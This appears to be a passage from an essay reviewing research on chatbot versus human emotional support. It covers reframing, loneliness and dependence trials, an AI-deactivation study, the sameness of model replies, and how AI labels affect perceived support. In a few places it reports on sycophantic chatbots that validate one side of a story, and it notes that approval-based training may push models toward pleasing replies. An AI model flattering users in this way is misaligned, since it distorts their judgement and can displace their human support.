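So the claim that a reframe works by its content is only partly reassuring. The same words may work equally well from either helper, but the labmate can truthfully say more. Some reframes are also testimony. "She told me last week that your data section was good" is persuasive because the speaker heard her say it, and a chatbot can't get the same effect by using similar words.

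The labmate, who shares an office with the student, will also notice if the student leaves the meeting red-faced or misses the next one. A chatbot gets this information only if the student comes back and mentions it, so monitoring is harder as well.

But a friend outside the department has also heard only one side, and a loyal friend may be quick to condemn the supervisor. A chatbot that admits it wasn't there may be fairer to the supervisor than the student's best friend. An AI that has heard only one side also doesn't necessarily distort the user's judgment right away. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, one conversation with a sycophantic AI didn't make people blame the other person more.

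### Help at any hour

The student may have no one but a chatbot to write to at two in the morning. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who turned to AI when the support around them fell short. It also found that some users had become worryingly dependent on access to the AI to cope with isolation.

The best-known trial of regular use is Fang and colleagues' *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. By the end, they were slightly less lonely but socialized slightly less, and they were more emotionally dependent on chatbots and showed more problematic use. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the time of year, including the holidays, could explain the changes in loneliness and socializing.

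The same trial gives better evidence on whom people would turn to next, because the researchers assigned conversation topics at random. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* reports that among people told to discuss personal matters, the share who would choose an AI for such conversations rose from 32% to 43%, while the share who would choose a human fell from 83% to 72%. Neither share changed much among people told to discuss impersonal topics. People whose chatbot validated their feelings more often shifted their preferences further toward AI, although this is only a correlation.

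A trial with a proper control group had less alarming results. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks on either a companion chatbot or word games. Compared with word games, the chatbot did not significantly improve or worsen loneliness, social health or relationships. Its users reported more desire to connect with others after one week and after two. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a study in which daily texting with an AI companion reduced loneliness less than texting with a randomly assigned peer, though the peers had met briefly beforehand.

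Taking AI away from existing users may reveal more than giving it to new ones. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and blocked more than thirty assistants. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. The two-week group also met more people face to face and felt more supported. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, although only 442 people answered that survey.

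These effects are small, and the break didn't improve people's emotional state. Participants also knew how long they had to go without AI, which could have affected their answers. The drop in loneliness is still surprising, because 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity and only about 3% of their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some wrote that they had asked friends, family or colleagues the questions they would normally have put to an AI, and asking a person provides some company as well as an answer.

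How long people had had an account predicted how much the break helped, but their usual daily time with AI didn't. This fits a gradual change of habits better than harm from heavy use itself. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, found a similar pattern over about a year among users of Character.AI, a platform for talking to AI characters. People whose social use of chatbots was greater at the end of the year spent less time with others in person, and this was linked to lower well-being. However, the links were weak, only 439 of the 1,182 users answered the second survey, and seeing few friends may lead people to use chatbots more.

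Ibrahim and colleagues tested one way that a chatbot could displace friends. Compared with people who had talked to a neutral AI, people who had one conversation with a sycophantic AI expected that it would take slightly more effort to get a friend, relative or partner to understand them (d = 0.18), and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26). In the three-week trial, though, users of the sycophantic AI spent no less time with other people. One late-night conversation about the meeting is therefore unlikely to do the student much harm. The risk is that the student starts having such conversations mostly with the chatbot and stops telling friends about bad days.

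### Does a borrowed reframe build the skill?

A person who gets a new reframe every evening might learn to write their own, or might stop trying. The students who talked to Laban and colleagues' robot reported understanding and controlling their emotions better by the end, but the study had no comparison group, so it can't show that the robot taught them anything. People wrote better reframes themselves after Liu and colleagues' combined replies, though only in the same sitting.

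Some evidence hints that using AI may make people feel less competent and autonomous. Two weeks after a break from AI, participants in Zhao and colleagues' study felt more competent and more autonomous than the comparison group, each by 0.18 standard deviations, though these differences weren't significant when the break ended. The questions covered people's general sense of competence, so the result can't show that using AI had weakened their ability to reappraise.

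Researchers could run the missing test fairly simply by having a chatbot offer reframes to one group for a month and only ask questions of another, then comparing how the two groups reappraise a new upsetting event without the chatbot. Until someone does this, the chance to practice reappraisal is one more reason to ask the student for a reframe before offering one.

### What the friend loses

Helping also seems to benefit the helper. Doré and colleagues (2017) studied people who spent three weeks on a website where users reframed one another's problems. Those who helped others more had larger drops in depressive symptoms, and their increased use of reappraisal in their own lives statistically accounted for much of this link. The finding is a correlation, and people who were already recovering may have had more energy to help. But a causal effect is plausible, because reframing other people's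 problems is practice for reframing one's own.

If the student talks to a chatbot about the draft meeting, nobody gets that practice. The labmate who might have helped also has one less reason to confide in the student next month. Zhang and colleagues point out that human relationships involve reciprocity and shared experiences, which AI companions may not provide.

AI could instead support the human helper. The review *Human 2.0?* describes a randomized trial in which an AI gave people suggestions as they wrote to someone who needed emotional support. Their expressed empathy increased more than a control group's, particularly among those who had struggled with it at first, and the researchers saw no sign that helpers relied too much on the tool. Sidik reports a similar proposal from Amit Goldenberg, one of the psychologists who studied GPT-4's reframes. He suggests that AI could offer wording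 to hotline volunteers who freeze when a conversation becomes too dark.

This arrangement also has drawbacks. A helper who pastes in a finished reframe gets very little practice at reframing. The recipient may also value it less, since Rubin and colleagues found that people felt a human's reply was less supportive if they even suspected AI help. A chatbot could avoid both problems by helping the student ask for support, such as by drafting a message to the labmate: "Can I tell you about that meeting? I'm still upset."

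### One model's habits, millions of users

A popular model that always interprets bosses' behavior charitably could repeat that interpretation to millions of people, while a friend with the same habit would reach only a few.

Bergner and colleagues give some idea of how alike models' replies are. They asked four language models, ordinary people and licensed mental health professionals how someone should respond to harassing messages such as "You're an idiot." GPT-4o then scored 3,652 replies on a scale from 1 to 7. In the table, the spread is the standard deviation, so a smaller number means the replies were more alike.

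| | Ordinary people | Professionals | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the person's perspective: average (spread) | 2.33 (1.42) | 2.64 (1.56) | 5.86 (0.38) |
| Encouraging action: average (spread) | 3.37 (1.80) | 2.74 (1.69) | 6.82 (0.45) |
| Share of suggestions that tackle the problem instead of avoiding it | 26% | 44% | 65% |

In a second study, 431 people read replies from GPT-4o, professionals and ordinary people, and GPT-4o's replies made them feel more heard and better able to cope, so the models' higher averages don't come only from GPT-4o favoring AI text. Scores for encouraging action vary little partly because they are near the top of the scale, but that doesn't explain the small spread in perspective-taking.

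GPT-4's reframes also have recognizable wording. Sidik lists "dedication", "boundaries" and "opportunity" among GPT-4's frequent words, while people more often wrote "trying", "feel" and "maybe". "Maybe" could be more useful to the student because it leaves room to disagree.

Models' preference for action might help most people, such as a student with a fixable draft, but it could be dangerous for some, such as a student whose supervisor controls their visa. Someone who asks three friends would probably hear different opinions and could notice that they conflict. Asking the same chatbot three times is a much weaker check, and trying another company's may not help much, since the models in *Too Categorical to be Human* agreed with one another more than people did. Training on users' approval could also push different companies' models toward the same pleasing replies.

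One clear advantage of scale is that a developer who finds that a model keeps inventing kind motives for users' supervisors can correct this for everyone at once, whereas nobody can correct millions of well-meaning friends who make the same mistake.

### Does it matter who offers the reframe?

Some of the evidence on labels supports the view that content is what matters. The penalty Rubin and colleagues found for AI-labeled replies came mainly from replies that emphasized sharing the person's feelings and caring about them. According to BFHU, the preference for humans was weaker for replies that only showed understanding. A reframe such as "The comments were about the structure" doesn't express shared feeling, so an AI label should weaken it less than it weakens "My heart aches for you."

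Research on persuasion is consistent with this. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policy. The messages moved their views by almost 10 percentage points on average. Labeling the source as an AI rather than a human expert made no difference, although most people believed the label. But an opinion about a policy, such as paying student athletes, is easier to change than a belief about oneself, such as not being cut out for research.

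Two findings count against the view. GPT-4's reframes lost some of their advantage when people knew an AI had written them. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* found that the AI label also made advice seem less reliable (d = 0.28), and a reframe can hardly work if the student doesn't believe it. Both findings are about ratings, so neither shows that a labeled reframe lowers distress less.

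A direct test would need four groups. Everyone would describe a recent upsetting event, then receive either comfort or a reframe, labeled as coming from either an AI or a person. If a reframe works through its content, the label should change the effect of comfort but not of the reframe. Detecting a gap of 0.3 standard deviations between those two label effects would take about 350 people per group, twice as many per group as the two-group trial of validation with and without a reframe. The total of about 1,400 is fewer than Rubin and colleagues recruited across their nine studies. The researchers would also have to ask people how they feel about the event again a week later, because a label that affects how warm a reply feels at the time may not affect how the person feels when they next remember the event.
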